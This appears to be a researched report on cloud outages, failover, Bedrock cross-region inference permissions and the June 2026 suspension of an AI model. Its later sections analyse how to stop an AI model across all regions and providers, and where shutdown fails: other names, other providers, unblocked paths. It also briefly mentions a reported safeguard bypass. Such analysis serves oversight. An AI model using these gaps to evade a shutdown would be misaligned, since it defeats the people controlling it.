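Facebook had programmed the DNS servers at its small sites to withdraw their routes if they lost contact with the data centres, because a site that cannot reach the data centres probably has a bad network connection. In this outage every site lost contact, so they all withdrew their routes. The DNS servers still worked, but resolvers could not reach them.

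*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, saw a burst of route changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. About ten minutes later, the resolver could no longer find an address for facebook.com. WhatsApp and Instagram, which belong to the same company, failed too. The resolver could find the address again at 21:20, after five and a half hours.

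### A safeguard for one site at a time

The rule that a site withdraws its route when it loses its connection to the backbone is sensible as long as some other site still works. If a small site in Madrid had been the only one to lose its connection, withdrawing its route would have sent resolvers in Spain to a DNS server elsewhere, and few users would have noticed.

A site that cannot reach the data centres may have a fault of its own, or the fault may lie in something that all the sites share. Withdrawing the site's route helps only if the fault is local. Each Facebook site checked separately whether it could reach the data centres, and the company's report mentions no limit on how many sites could withdraw at once. When the backbone failed, none of them could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their routes together.

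Route 53's last-resort mode and the cut-off in Google's automatic draining both set such a limit. A similar rule might have kept some of Facebook's DNS servers reachable, but the service would still have failed, because a phone that found a small site would have had no path to a data centre. Facebook describes the loss of DNS as a second problem that made the first one worse.

Facebook was still announcing a larger block, 129.134.0.0/17, that included one of the withdrawn prefixes, 129.134.30.0/23. Routers could still use the larger block to send packets for those DNS servers towards Facebook, but the packets presumably got no further because they then had to cross the broken backbone.

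The same failure kept engineers from reaching the data centres over either the normal network or the separate emergency network. It also disabled many of their diagnostic tools, which needed DNS. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

Once the engineers had restored the backbone, they still could not let all users back at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to full load could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed caches. The engineers increased the load gradually, as they had practised in storm tests, although none of those tests had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

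### AWS empties a database's record

DynamoDB is an Amazon database that customers and other AWS services use. In each region, programs find it by looking up a name that leads to a large, changing group of load balancers. Two kinds of program keep the DNS record for that name up to date. A Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers and their weights. Three Enactors, each in a different availability zone, independently copy the plans into Route 53, so that updates continue if one fails.

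AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains how two Enactors emptied the record. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was as follows:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use and starts to apply it, but unusual delays hold it up.
2. Enactor B applies plan 110 to all the names and then starts deleting plans that are much older.
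3. Enactor A finally reaches the region's main DynamoDB name and replaces plan 110 with plan 100. It does not repeat its check, so it doesn't notice that plan 100 is now out of date.
4. Enactor B deletes plan 100 because of its age, and every address disappears from the record.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two programs act in the wrong order. The deletion also kept the system from applying any later plan, so people had to repair the record by hand.

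The DNS record became empty at 06:48 UTC on 20 October. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 07:38. By 08:15, a temporary measure let some of AWS's internal services connect again, and by 09:25 the record was complete. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as stored DNS answers expired.

Virtual servers already running stayed healthy throughout, but starting new ones was a problem for 14 hours. AWS's launch system holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it through regular checks that need DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and AWS does not start new servers on a machine without one. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to renew that they timed out again before it could finish. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. All the machines had leases again by 12:28, but a backlog then delayed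 the network settings of new servers until 17:36.

### Health checks that remove working servers

The late network settings disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer. A separate system tests the load balancer's machines and the backends behind them, and takes them out of DNS if they fail. That morning the testing system put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some tests failed even though the load balancers and backends were healthy. Those that failed one test might pass the next, and the system would put them back in DNS.

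These reversals increased the load on the testing system until its results were delayed. The delays triggered automatic failover between zones, which took more capacity out of service. Applications had connection errors if the remaining capacity could not handle their traffic.

AWS detected the problem at 13:52. At 16:36, engineers turned automatic failover off, all the healthy capacity came back, and the errors stopped. They turned it on again at 21:09, after launches had recovered. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when checks fail, the kind of limit that Facebook's DNS sites seem to have lacked.

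Turning failover off was right because the servers worked and the checks were wrong. If a zone had really lost power, turning failover off would have kept sending users to dead machines. Engineers therefore need other evidence, such as traffic from real users, before they override the checks.

From 14:04, failed checks led AWS's automation to terminate some of the servers behind Lambda, the AWS service that runs customers' programs on demand. Replacements were hard to start at the time, so AWS had to slow down less urgent work. Lambda had enough servers again by 18:27, and AWS then gradually lifted the limits and cleared the last backlogs by 21:15.

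Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a more recent case. On 29 September 2026, Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft's customers use AI models, had failures in the Sweden Central region for almost six hours. An update had emptied some caches during a busy period, and traffic to a service that looks up account information rose to about 20 times its normal level. The surge used up the available network connections. The database was healthy, but each copy of the service had to connect to it to pass a health check. Copies that could not connect failed the check, and Azure automatically restarted them.

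Each restart left fewer copies to handle the load. Engineers tried changing the number of copies and adding computing resources, but neither worked. At 15:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer used a remote connection, and the service had recovered 18 minutes later.

This case is a reason not to test a shared database in every health check, because every copy of the program can then fail its check at once. When a check fails because the local database is down, moving users to another region can help, but restarting the program usually doesn't, because the fault is outside it.

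Checks can also pass too early. The next day, an Azure update marked some network gateways as healthy before they had loaded their routing settings. The update then moved on to the second gateway of a pair before the first was ready, so some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch their settings, the gateways loaded locally stored copies, and connections returned.

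### Who could use copies in other regions

DynamoDB customers with global tables, which keep copies of the same data in several regions, could still use the copies outside Virginia. Changes took much longer than usual to copy to and from Virginia, and the copies caught up by 09:32. An application configured with only the Virginia hostname would still have failed, even if its data existed elsewhere.

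Rogers (2025), of the data centre research organisation Uptime Institute, writes that applications built across regions kept running. Most of the affected companies had probably decided that building this way was not worth the expense. Rogers considers their reasoning understandable, because average availability was high in 2024 and 29 of the 116 cloud regions in an Uptime study had no incidents that year.

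*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that applications running in several regions still failed if they relied on something in Virginia. AWS's own report supports this. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one type of login could not run queries in Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, because Redshift looked up user groups in Virginia.

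AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but customers still could not open support cases. The site relied on a system that supplied account information, and AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if a request failed. This time the system returned invalid answers, which made the site block legitimate users.

### Azure Front Door: one fault at every entrance

Azure Front Door does a similar job to Google's global load balancer. Users connect to one of more than 210 edge sites, and servers there pass users' requests to the customer's own servers, called origins. Hundreds of thousands of customers share these edge servers, so each server holds settings for many customers.

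On 29 October 2025, a series of changes across two versions of the control plane produced settings that the edge servers could not handle. Microsoft releases such changes in stages and checks the servers' health at each one. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that these checks all passed because the servers crashed only later, while removing old settings in the background. By then, the change had reached the whole network. The release system had also saved the bad settings as the "last known good" version, the copy it keeps for automatic repairs.

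In its earlier review, quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), Microsoft blamed a defect that let the change bypass safety validation. The later account is more detailed and probably more accurate.

The outage lasted from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice from Cambrionix, an affected company. It disrupted customers' websites, Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and Microsoft's sign-in service, and InfoQ mentions reports of problems at Starbucks and Dairy Queen.

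ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that outside tests could reach Microsoft's network, but requests failed at the edge before they got to any origin. Some attempts ended within about 10 milliseconds, and others timed out or returned error 503. A failed site could be next to a working one, so there was no single region to avoid. As servers dropped out, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded many of them. Having origins on three continents gave a customer no extra protection if all its users entered through Front Door.

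A smaller Front Door outage three weeks earlier mainly affected Europe and Africa. The staged release blocked the bad settings at first, but engineers later bypassed this protection during a manual clean-up. Even then, the problem did not reach every region.

On 29 October, Microsoft blocked all changes at 17:30 and began restoring older settings at 17:40. Recovery was slow because the main program on each edge server had crashed and taken the traffic-handling programs down with it. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Azure Front Door* that a restart using settings stored on the server normally took about an hour. A defect had made those settings unusable, so servers had to rebuild every customer's settings from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

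### Going around Front Door

Microsoft's web portal for managing Azure also ran behind Front Door. At 17:26, engineers moved it to a direct connection. Customers could manage their systems with command-line tools in the meantime, according to status messages collected in Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025).

By 17:59, more than two hours into the outage, Microsoft was suggesting that customers use Traffic Manager, its DNS-based load balancer, to send users directly to their origins. Customers who had not set it up beforehand needed to change their DNS records during the outage and wait for the old answers to expire. The origins also had to accept connections from the public and have enough capacity for all the traffic, including requests that Front Door's caches would normally answer.

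Microsoft has since described several ways to prepare such a detour. A customer can keep a regional gateway with its own security filter, normally closed to the public, and open it when Front Door fails. It can also pay for a second CDN and send it perhaps 10% of the traffic at all times, so that the CDN's caches are ready. The cheapest option is to send users straight to the origins, but harmful requests then arrive unchecked if the customer's only security filter is in Front Door.

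Like the backups for Google's global balancer, these detours also let a customer send users around a deliberate block at Front Door. Microsoft now runs a separate set of entrances for its own critical services. In February 2026, it simulated the complete loss of Front Door, and Tiwari and colleagues report that the critical services switched over without any effect on traffic.

The safety measures also slowed deliberate changes. Before the outage, a customer's new setting reached all the edge sites in about 5 to 10 minutes. Microsoft then blocked such changes until 5 November. Afterwards they took about 45 minutes, which fell to 20 minutes by March 2026. During the week-long block, a customer who wanted to close a website could not add a Front Door rule to do it, and had to change the site's DNS record or stop the origins.

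### What kept working

The table compares what users and programs could still do in the three outages. Some entries are inferences from the operators' reports.

| | Facebook | DynamoDB in Virginia | Azure Front Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open connections | Of no use, because requests had to cross the backbone | Probably continued | Broke on edge servers that crashed |
| Known addresses | Some still had a route, but the service did not work | Probably worked | Origins could be reached if they accepted direct connections |
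| Alternative entrances | None for users | Copies in other regions | Traffic Manager or a second CDN |
| Programs that need no incoming traffic | Could run, but not exchange data with other data centres | Continued unless they needed DynamoDB or another failed service | Continued unless they needed a service behind Front Door |

The evidence for the DynamoDB column is indirect. AWS says programs could not establish new connections, which suggests that existing ones survived. Its engineers also reconnected some internal services more than an hour before they fully restored DNS. The database was therefore accepting requests from programs that could find it.

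During Facebook's outage, even people whose devices already had its address could not reach it. In the first hour, traffic between Facebook's network and WARP, a Cloudflare service that carries people's internet traffic, disappeared worldwide. If stored addresses or open connections had still worked, some of that traffic should have remained.

The difference comes from where each failure occurred. The empty DynamoDB DNS record only prevented clients from finding the database. The Front Door crash disabled one entry point, and customers could send traffic through another. Facebook's backbone connected every entry point to the data, so when it failed, traffic had no other route.

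### Unreachable and stopped

A service that only answers requests does almost nothing when none arrive, so making it unreachable has nearly the same effect as stopping it, for as long as it stays unreachable. The fall in power use at Facebook's data centres suggests that much of their normal work had stopped, although Facebook did not say how much continued.

The effect is much smaller for programs that work from a timer, a queue or data they already have. A virtual server in Virginia could continue a long calculation it had already started while DynamoDB had no address, if the calculation did not use the database. A program behind Front Door could still send requests to other services, because Front Door handles only incoming traffic.

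Some work also waits until the path reopens, as SparkPost's queued mail did in Oregon. The part of Lambda that collects tasks from message queues failed during the DynamoDB outage and did not restart by itself. After engineers restored it at 11:40, AWS worked through all the waiting tasks in less than an hour and a half, and nobody had to send them again.

An unreachable service can return as soon as someone repairs the network path to it. Facebook's data centres still had their programs and data, and when the backbone network was restored, the rest came back too. Anyone who keeps a service off by blocking traffic to it must block every path, including any that its engineers open later.

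Cutting the network routes to servers can make them harder to stop. Facebook's engineers lost remote access when users lost service, so they could not have shut down the servers that way during the outage. To end the work servers are doing, it is safer to stop them first, while remote access still works, and then cut the routes.

The directing layer also serves people who are not using the affected service. When Facebook became unreachable, its apps kept retrying and its users kept reloading. Martinho and Strickx report that resolvers around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual. Cloudflare's resolver still answered most queries in under 10 milliseconds, but Krebs on Security (2021) describes slow networks at many organisations. It also cites a 40% global increase in stray DNS traffic, measured by Packet Clearing House, which helps run internet infrastructure.

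The harm is greater when many companies share the part that fails. Facebook's DNS servers answered queries for one company's services, so retries caused most of the harm to others. DynamoDB and Front Door served thousands of unrelated businesses. Rogers cites more than 16 million problem reports from users during the AWS outage, though one person can file several and many affected people file none.

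Any plan to disable DNS or routing on purpose has to account for this damage too. A narrower change does less damage. For example, to take a single website behind Front Door offline, its operator can delete the site's DNS records and stop its origins without disrupting other customers on the same edge servers.

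## Amazon Bedrock: AI model requests sent to any region

Amazon Bedrock lets AWS customers use AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies without running the models themselves. A program sends Bedrock a prompt and receives the model's answer. Bedrock can produce the answer, a step called inference, in a different region from the one the program contacted.

Requests to an AI model are easier to move than most of the work described so far. A request usually contains everything the model needs, so any region with a copy of the model and free processors can answer it without first needing a copy of the customer's database.

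### Source region, profile and destination

A program sends its request to Bedrock's address in one region, called the source region. Bedrock can then pass the request to a destination region, where the model runs. An inference profile identifies a model and the regions that may process requests to it.

The program chooses how far a request may travel by the model name it sends. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three options, shown here with the names for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model:

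| Option | Name in the request | Where Bedrock may run the model |
|---|---|---|
| In-region | anthropic.claude-fable-5 | Only in the source region |
| Geographic | us.anthropic.claude-fable-5 | In the regions of the US profile |
| Global | global.anthropic.claude-fable-5 | In any supported commercial region |

Commercial regions are AWS's ordinary ones, as opposed to those it runs for the US government. Global routing is the newest option. AWS launched cross-region inference in August 2024 with fixed sets of regions, then introduced worldwide routing in September 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*) and extended it to OpenAI's models in August 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026). For many models, global routing costs about 10% less than geographic routing, so customers have a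 reason to choose it even if they never think about outages.

Suppose a program calls the global profile from Virginia and Bedrock runs the model in Tokyo. AWS carries the prompt there and the answer back over its own network, so the program never contacts Tokyo and the move needs no new DNS answer or public route. The customer's log stays in Virginia, but a field in each entry names the region where the request ran.

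Some AWS regions are off until a customer enables them, but Bedrock can send AI model requests to them even while they are off.

### Where Claude Fable 5 can run

AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's reference page, lists 33 source regions for the global profile. The list includes Bahrain and the UAE, although AWS had said in April 2026, before the model launched on 9 June, that Bahrain was unavailable and the UAE unreliable. The list therefore shows where AWS offers the profile, but a listed region may not be working.

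Customers can call the US profile from six regions, two of them in Canada:

| Source region | Where the US profile may run the model |
|---|---|
| Virginia, Ohio or Oregon | Virginia, Ohio, Oregon |
| Northern California | Northern California, Virginia, Ohio, Oregon |
| Canada (Central) | Canada (Central), Virginia, Ohio, Oregon |
| Calgary | Calgary, Virginia, Ohio, Oregon |

A customer who wants Fable 5 to run in one known region can only use Virginia, through a separate address called bedrock-mantle. According to AWS's *Regional availability by endpoints*, the main address, bedrock-runtime, exists in every region that has Bedrock, but it offers Fable 5 only through geographic or global profiles. Fable 5 has no European profile, so a company in Frankfurt can either call the global profile there or contact a region in North America.

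Other recent Claude models follow a similar pattern. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have European profiles, but neither has an in-region option outside the US government regions. Opus 5.5 has in-region options in Virginia, London and Melbourne. Customers of these models normally run in several regions and often cannot restrict themselves to one.

### The permission check for global requests

AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains what Bedrock checks before it accepts a global request. The caller needs permission for three things:

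1. The global inference profile in the source region.
2. The model in the source region.
3. The model as a global resource, whose identifier contains no region.

If any of the three permissions is missing, Bedrock rejects the request, so customers can turn off global routing for a user by removing one of them. They can also write an explicit deny rule, which still applies if someone later restores the permission by mistake. A service control policy can block global routing across all of an organisation's accounts.

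Many companies already have such policies to keep staff out of certain regions. They usually test a value called the requested region. In the first two checks, that value is the source region. In the third, AWS sets it to "unspecified", whichever region the request goes to.

So a company can forbid Oregon and still have its prompts processed there. The table shows how three rules would affect a request from a program in Virginia to Fable 5's global profile, assuming the caller has all three permissions.

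| Check | Requested region | Deny Oregon | Deny all except Virginia and Ohio | Deny "unspecified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global profile | Virginia | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Model in the source region | Virginia | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Model as a global resource | "unspecified" | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Outcome | | Request may run in Oregon | Refused | Refused |

The rule against Oregon would block a program that used Oregon as its source region, but it does not stop requests from being routed there from another region, because the word "Oregon" does not appear in the check. To turn off global routing across an organisation, AWS recommends a policy that denies Bedrock requests if the requested region is "unspecified" and the profile's name begins with "global".

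The middle rule, a list of approved regions, blocks global requests even unintentionally, because "unspecified" isn't on the list. A company that wants global routing can add "unspecified" to the list or exempt only the model checks that include an inference profile identifier. The exemption avoids allowing "unspecified" for other AWS services. It still doesn't let a program make calls from a forbidden source region, because the first check includes the source region but no profile identifier.

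A customer cannot use the requested region to exclude only Oregon from global routing. The third check has the same value for every destination, so the customer has to allow all of them or none.

### Geographic profiles and a single denied region

A rule that names a region affects a geographic profile, often more than the rule's author intended. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* tells customers to allow the model in the source region and in every destination region the profile lists. If a company denies Oregon and a program calls the US profile from Virginia, the request can fail even though Virginia and Ohio are both allowed.

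AWS's documentation differs slightly on when a request fails. According to the geographic guide, a request fails when Bedrock tries to route it to a forbidden region, so some requests would still work. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* says a request fails if an organisation's policy blocks any destination, even if others remain allowed. On either account, a customer can't use a deny rule to make Bedrock skip Oregon and keep using the other two regions.

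Calling from another source region sometimes keeps requests out of an unwanted region. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, the US profile can send requests to Virginia, Ohio or Oregon when the program calls from Ohio, but only to Virginia or Oregon when it calls from Oregon, so a company that wants to avoid Ohio could call from Oregon. This doesn't work for a company that wants to avoid Oregon when using Fable 5, because all six source regions have Oregon on their destination lists.

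AWS promises that the destinations of an existing geographic profile will never change and that new regions will get new profiles. The global profile's list of destinations, however, can grow whenever AWS adds a region, so a legal review done in June may not cover every country on the list by December.

### Busy regions and dark regions

Bedrock chooses a destination based on each region's load and spare capacity, the delay, and whether the model is available there, according to AWS's *Unlock global AI inference scalability using new global cross-Region inference*. It tries the source region first and uses others as needed, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cross-region inference* (2024) also notes. Google's global load balancer similarly sends requests to other regions when the nearest one is full.

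A small demonstration suggests that Bedrock often runs requests outside the source region. HKU SPACE's *Implementing resilience patterns with Amazon Bedrock and LLM gateway*, a copy of an AWS article, describes ten requests from each of two accounts. Bedrock ran the first account's requests in Ohio (seven) and Oregon (three), and the second's in Virginia (two), Ohio (three) and Oregon (five). Whichever region was the source, at least three of the first account's requests and five of the second's ran elsewhere. The demonstration involved no outage, though twenty requests are too few to estimate the usual share.

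AWS documents much less about what happens when a region fails. It says it continuously monitors where models are available, and mentions disaster recovery once as a use for global routing. AWS's *Planning for failure* lists inference profiles under redundancy, but describes them only as a way to handle bursts of traffic. In a table of responsibilities during a failure, AWS assigns Bedrock to route requests for one model across regions. None of these guides gives a test interval, a failure threshold or a time to switch, so readers can't calculate a worst-case delay as they can for Route 53.

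It is still reasonable to expect Bedrock to avoid a region whose servers have stopped, because a system that looks for spare capacity should find none there. It is unknown how many requests would fail before Bedrock detected the outage.

AWS's guides to cross-region inference don't describe an automatic remedy for losing the source region itself. Each Bedrock address belongs to one region, so a program set up to call Oregon must reach Oregon before Bedrock can send the request elsewhere. During the 20-minute fault in July 2026, a program outside the region would probably have timed out with any profile, including a global one.

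The customer can prepare for this by letting the program call a second source region. That region needs its own permissions, and the customer must check the quota there in advance because AWS manages quotas by source region. Bedrock can spread a batch job over several regions, but it delivers the output to storage in the source region, so finished work could be inaccessible until that region recovers.

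Having several destinations also does not protect against a fault they share. On 12 May 2025, requests sent from Virginia through the cross-region profile for Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at an increased rate at intervals between 15:19 and 17:59 UTC, according to *Bedrock API issues with Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025), a copy of AWS's notice. AWS's notice of the same name for Oregon gives identical times. Two regions rarely develop the same fault at the same minute, so the cause was probably something they share, such as the routing software or the pool of servers behind the profile.

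### One region and three aims

Suppose a company calls Fable 5 from Virginia. The company wants none of its requests processed in Oregon, AWS may one day need to handle an outage in its Oregon region, and an authority wants the model stopped. Each of these aims depends on a different setting.

| Aim | Setting that serves it | Who controls the setting |
|---|---|---|
| No processing in Oregon | In-region use in Virginia, with global and US profiles denied | The customer |
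| Continued service when Oregon is dark | A profile with other destinations, and a second source region if the program calls Oregon | The customer chooses these beforehand, and AWS routes each request |
| No use of the model anywhere on Bedrock | Refusal of all requests that name the model | AWS |

The first aim, keeping requests out of Oregon, works against the second, surviving an outage. Once the company has denied both profiles, its requests stay out of Oregon, and it can confirm this from the region field in its logs. But Virginia is the only region with in-region access to Fable 5, so if Virginia fails, the company loses access to the model unless someone relaxes the rules during the emergency. A company that only wanted to survive an outage would allow as many destinations as possible.

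Most of these settings don help the authority. If it shuts down Oregon, Bedrock can send the work to Virginia or Ohio, just as it can when Oregon fails. If every US region went offline, a program that called the global profile from Frankfurt could still get answers from any remaining region that runs the model. The authority could order the company to deny access to Fable 5 by name, but that would work only in that company's accounts.

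AWS can refuse all customers' requests for the model. Such a suspension, like that of Fable 5 in June 2026, blocks the model by name, so it works regardless of which regions have copies or spare capacity. But the authority needs AWS to cooperate, and if only AWS refused requests, the model would still be available elsewhere, as Fable 5 is on Google Cloud.

### The same choice at Microsoft and Google

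Microsoft sells access to AI models through a service called Foundry, and Google through its Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Both have close equivalents of Bedrock's three options:

| Where the model may run | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Global profile | Global deployment | Global endpoint |
| Within a larger area | Geographic profile | Data zone deployment | Multi-region endpoint |
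| In one region | In-region | Standard or regional deployment | Regional endpoint |

The names are slightly misleading about where the services process data. According to Microsoft's documentation as of September 2026, quoted by the Japanese company TIMEWELL, even a standard deployment could process prompts in other regions of the same geography. Microsoft also reserves the right to add regions to its data zones without notice, whereas AWS keeps the region lists of its geographic profiles fixed. Microsoft's European data zone covered nine countries in May 2026.

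A Microsoft customer can ban global processing with a policy that names a deployment type, which avoids the trouble with "unspecified". But Microsoft's example bans only Global Standard, so the customer has to repeat the rule for the other global types. Even then, the rules may not cover instant access, a preview feature, because it lets a program call a model in any Azure region without creating a deployment.

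Microsoft's global deployments send traffic to whichever data centres are available, but an interruption in the customer's primary region affects all traffic routed there first. Microsoft states that Foundry has no automatic failover and advises customers to create a second resource in another region, behind a gateway that switches to it when the first stops responding. If both resources are in the same data zone, they draw on the same pool of capacity, so the second protects against losing the entry point in the first region but does little about a shortage of processors.

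Microsoft estimates that recovery takes minutes if both regions are already active, 30 minutes to 2 hours if the second has its models ready, and 2 to 8 hours if someone still has to deploy them.

Google makes the clearest promise of failover. In *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI*, Lyall and Li (2026) write that the global endpoint fails over across the world, multi-region endpoints across regions within the US or the EU, and regional endpoints only between zones. They cite protection from a single-region outage as a reason to use multi-region endpoints, but give no switching times.

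The global address also contains no region name. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* explains that Google ends the user's encrypted connection as close to the user as possible, so the customer has no source region that could fail. However, customers using the global endpoint cannot control which region a request goes to, and Google Cloud warns that they also cannot know the region when they make the request.

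According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, regional endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and newer models such as Fable 5 need a global or multi-region endpoint. Regional and multi-region endpoints cost 10% more than global ones.

An outage on 27 February 2026 is a reason for some caution about Google's promise. For almost two hours, requests to Google's own Gemini models failed more often than usual in US regions and on the global endpoint, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026), a copy of Google's report. If only the US regions had been faulty, the global endpoint should have sent its requests to other continents. Either it kept using the failing regions, or the fault was in a part that all of them shared.

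## Stopping an AI model everywhere: the June 2026 suspension and proposals for an uncooperative system

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic began refusing every request for two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The suspension covered all customers in all regions, and Fable 5 stayed off for about 18 days. Anthropic's other models remained available.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who use it to defend software against attack. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 had gone on sale only three days earlier, through Anthropic itself, AWS, Microsoft Foundry and other platforms.

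### An order about nationality

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States.

The restriction depended on users' nationality rather than their location, so blocking requests from abroad would have missed some of the people it covered, such as a Canadian in Ohio. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality when a request arrived, so it turned both models off for everyone.

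The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes a policy expert who called the order "cartoonish" and a security researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

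### The hours before the cut-off

Companies' status pages record when they announced the suspension, which may differ from when requests began to fail. The software developer Willison (2026) measured the cut-off directly, using a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's API, the interface for programs. The announcement times below come from IsDown (2026), IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

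| Eastern time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm, 12 June | 21:21 | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 pm | 00:50 | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| 9:01 pm | 01:01 | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and in Claude Code |
| 9:26 pm | 01:26 | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:57 pm | 01:57 | Willison's script gets its last answer from Fable 5 |
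| 9:59 pm | 01:59 | The API refuses the script's next request |
| 10:03 pm | 02:03 | Anthropic reports elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model |
| 4:25 am, 13 June | 08:25 | The web hosting company Netlify reports that requests for Fable 5 are failing |

Willison could therefore use Fable 5 for more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived, and for over an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension. One request succeeded and the next, a minute later, failed, so most of the delay probably came from deciding what to do and preparing it, not from the time a refusal takes to spread. However, Willison tested only one account and did not test the model on AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, so other users may have lost access earlier or later.

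Netlify closed its incident on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned. As with the Oregon outage, the closing time on a status page is poor evidence of when a service worked again.

### Errors and older models

The API refused Willison's request with error 404 ("not found") and a message recommending Opus 4.8. In *America Switched Off My AI* (2026), a user in South Africa recalls getting a vaguer message in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which said that the model might not exist or that the account might not have access to it.

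The choice of status code matters because programs respond differently to each one. Google's load balancer returns 503 when it has no healthy backend, and many programs treat that as a temporary failure and retry. After a 404, a program normally gives up. A program that tried another region instead would have received the same response there.

LLM Gateway, which offers models from many companies through one interface, describes a slightly different response in *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*. It blocked the model by name, returning error 410, the code for something that has been removed, whether a customer had chosen the route through Anthropic or the one through Bedrock. It also took Fable 5 off the list of models that its software could substitute for another. The company attributed these changes to "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and did not date the notice, so it may concern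 a separate dispute.

Neither Anthropic's API nor LLM Gateway switched these requests to another model. Both told customers to choose one themselves. Claude Code can automatically switch to a fallback model when the chosen one is overloaded or unavailable, according to its documentation as summarised in the Japanese article *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*. The South African user still got an error, so at least some installations did not switch.

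Anthropic also uses fallback for single requests. Constellation Research reports that if Anthropic's safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Claude Code and several other Anthropic products rerun it on Opus 4.8 and label the answer with the model that produced it. This fallback depends on the request's content, so the user's next request can still go to Fable 5, whereas the suspension applied regardless of content.

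Fallback has the same weakness as failover between regions, because the substitute needs spare capacity for the extra work. Anthropic reported the errors on Opus 4.8 four minutes after the API refused Willison's request, which would fit a sudden arrival of Fable 5's users. But the timing may be a coincidence. The listing gives no cause, and Opus 4.8 had also had elevated errors on 8 June, before Fable 5 was on sale.

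### Why one refusal works in every region

A request to a hosted model must name the model. On Bedrock, the US and global names that AWS lists for Fable 5 both contain "anthropic.claude-fable-5". A rule that blocks requests containing that text therefore works whichever region Bedrock would have chosen. AWS did not explain how it blocked the model.

Failover does not undo such a refusal, because no location has failed. The servers could pass their health checks while the platform rejected every request for one model.

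Each company that ran the model had to refuse requests separately. Anthropic could refuse requests to its own API, but it had to ask AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions". If AWS had declined, Bedrock's customers could have kept using Fable 5 from any region.

Access was easier to cut off at companies that only pass requests on. Such a company has no copy of the model, so its requests fail as soon as its suppliers refuse them, whether or not it cooperates. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, and Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced the same for Vercel's customers. Netlify reported only that requests were failing.

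A rule that refuses a model by name must also cover every name the model has. If the directive had mentioned only Fable 5, partners could have continued to use the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5. An operator could evade an order by renaming the model, because a rule against the old name would not block the new one.

The refusal also stops long tasks. A tool like Claude Code sends the model a new request after each step, so the task halts at the next request. But a program the model has already started on the user's computer, such as a large download, can finish without the model.

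### What stayed in place

Anthropic did not have to destroy or dismantle anything to comply, so it could restore Fable 5 quickly once permitted. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and Anthropic said AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow as quickly as possible. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, in a post copied by TraeAI (2026).

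By 30 June, some organisations were already using Fable 5's underlying model as Mythos 5 while Fable 5 itself was still off for everyone, so the stored model, the servers and the software to run it must all have been available.

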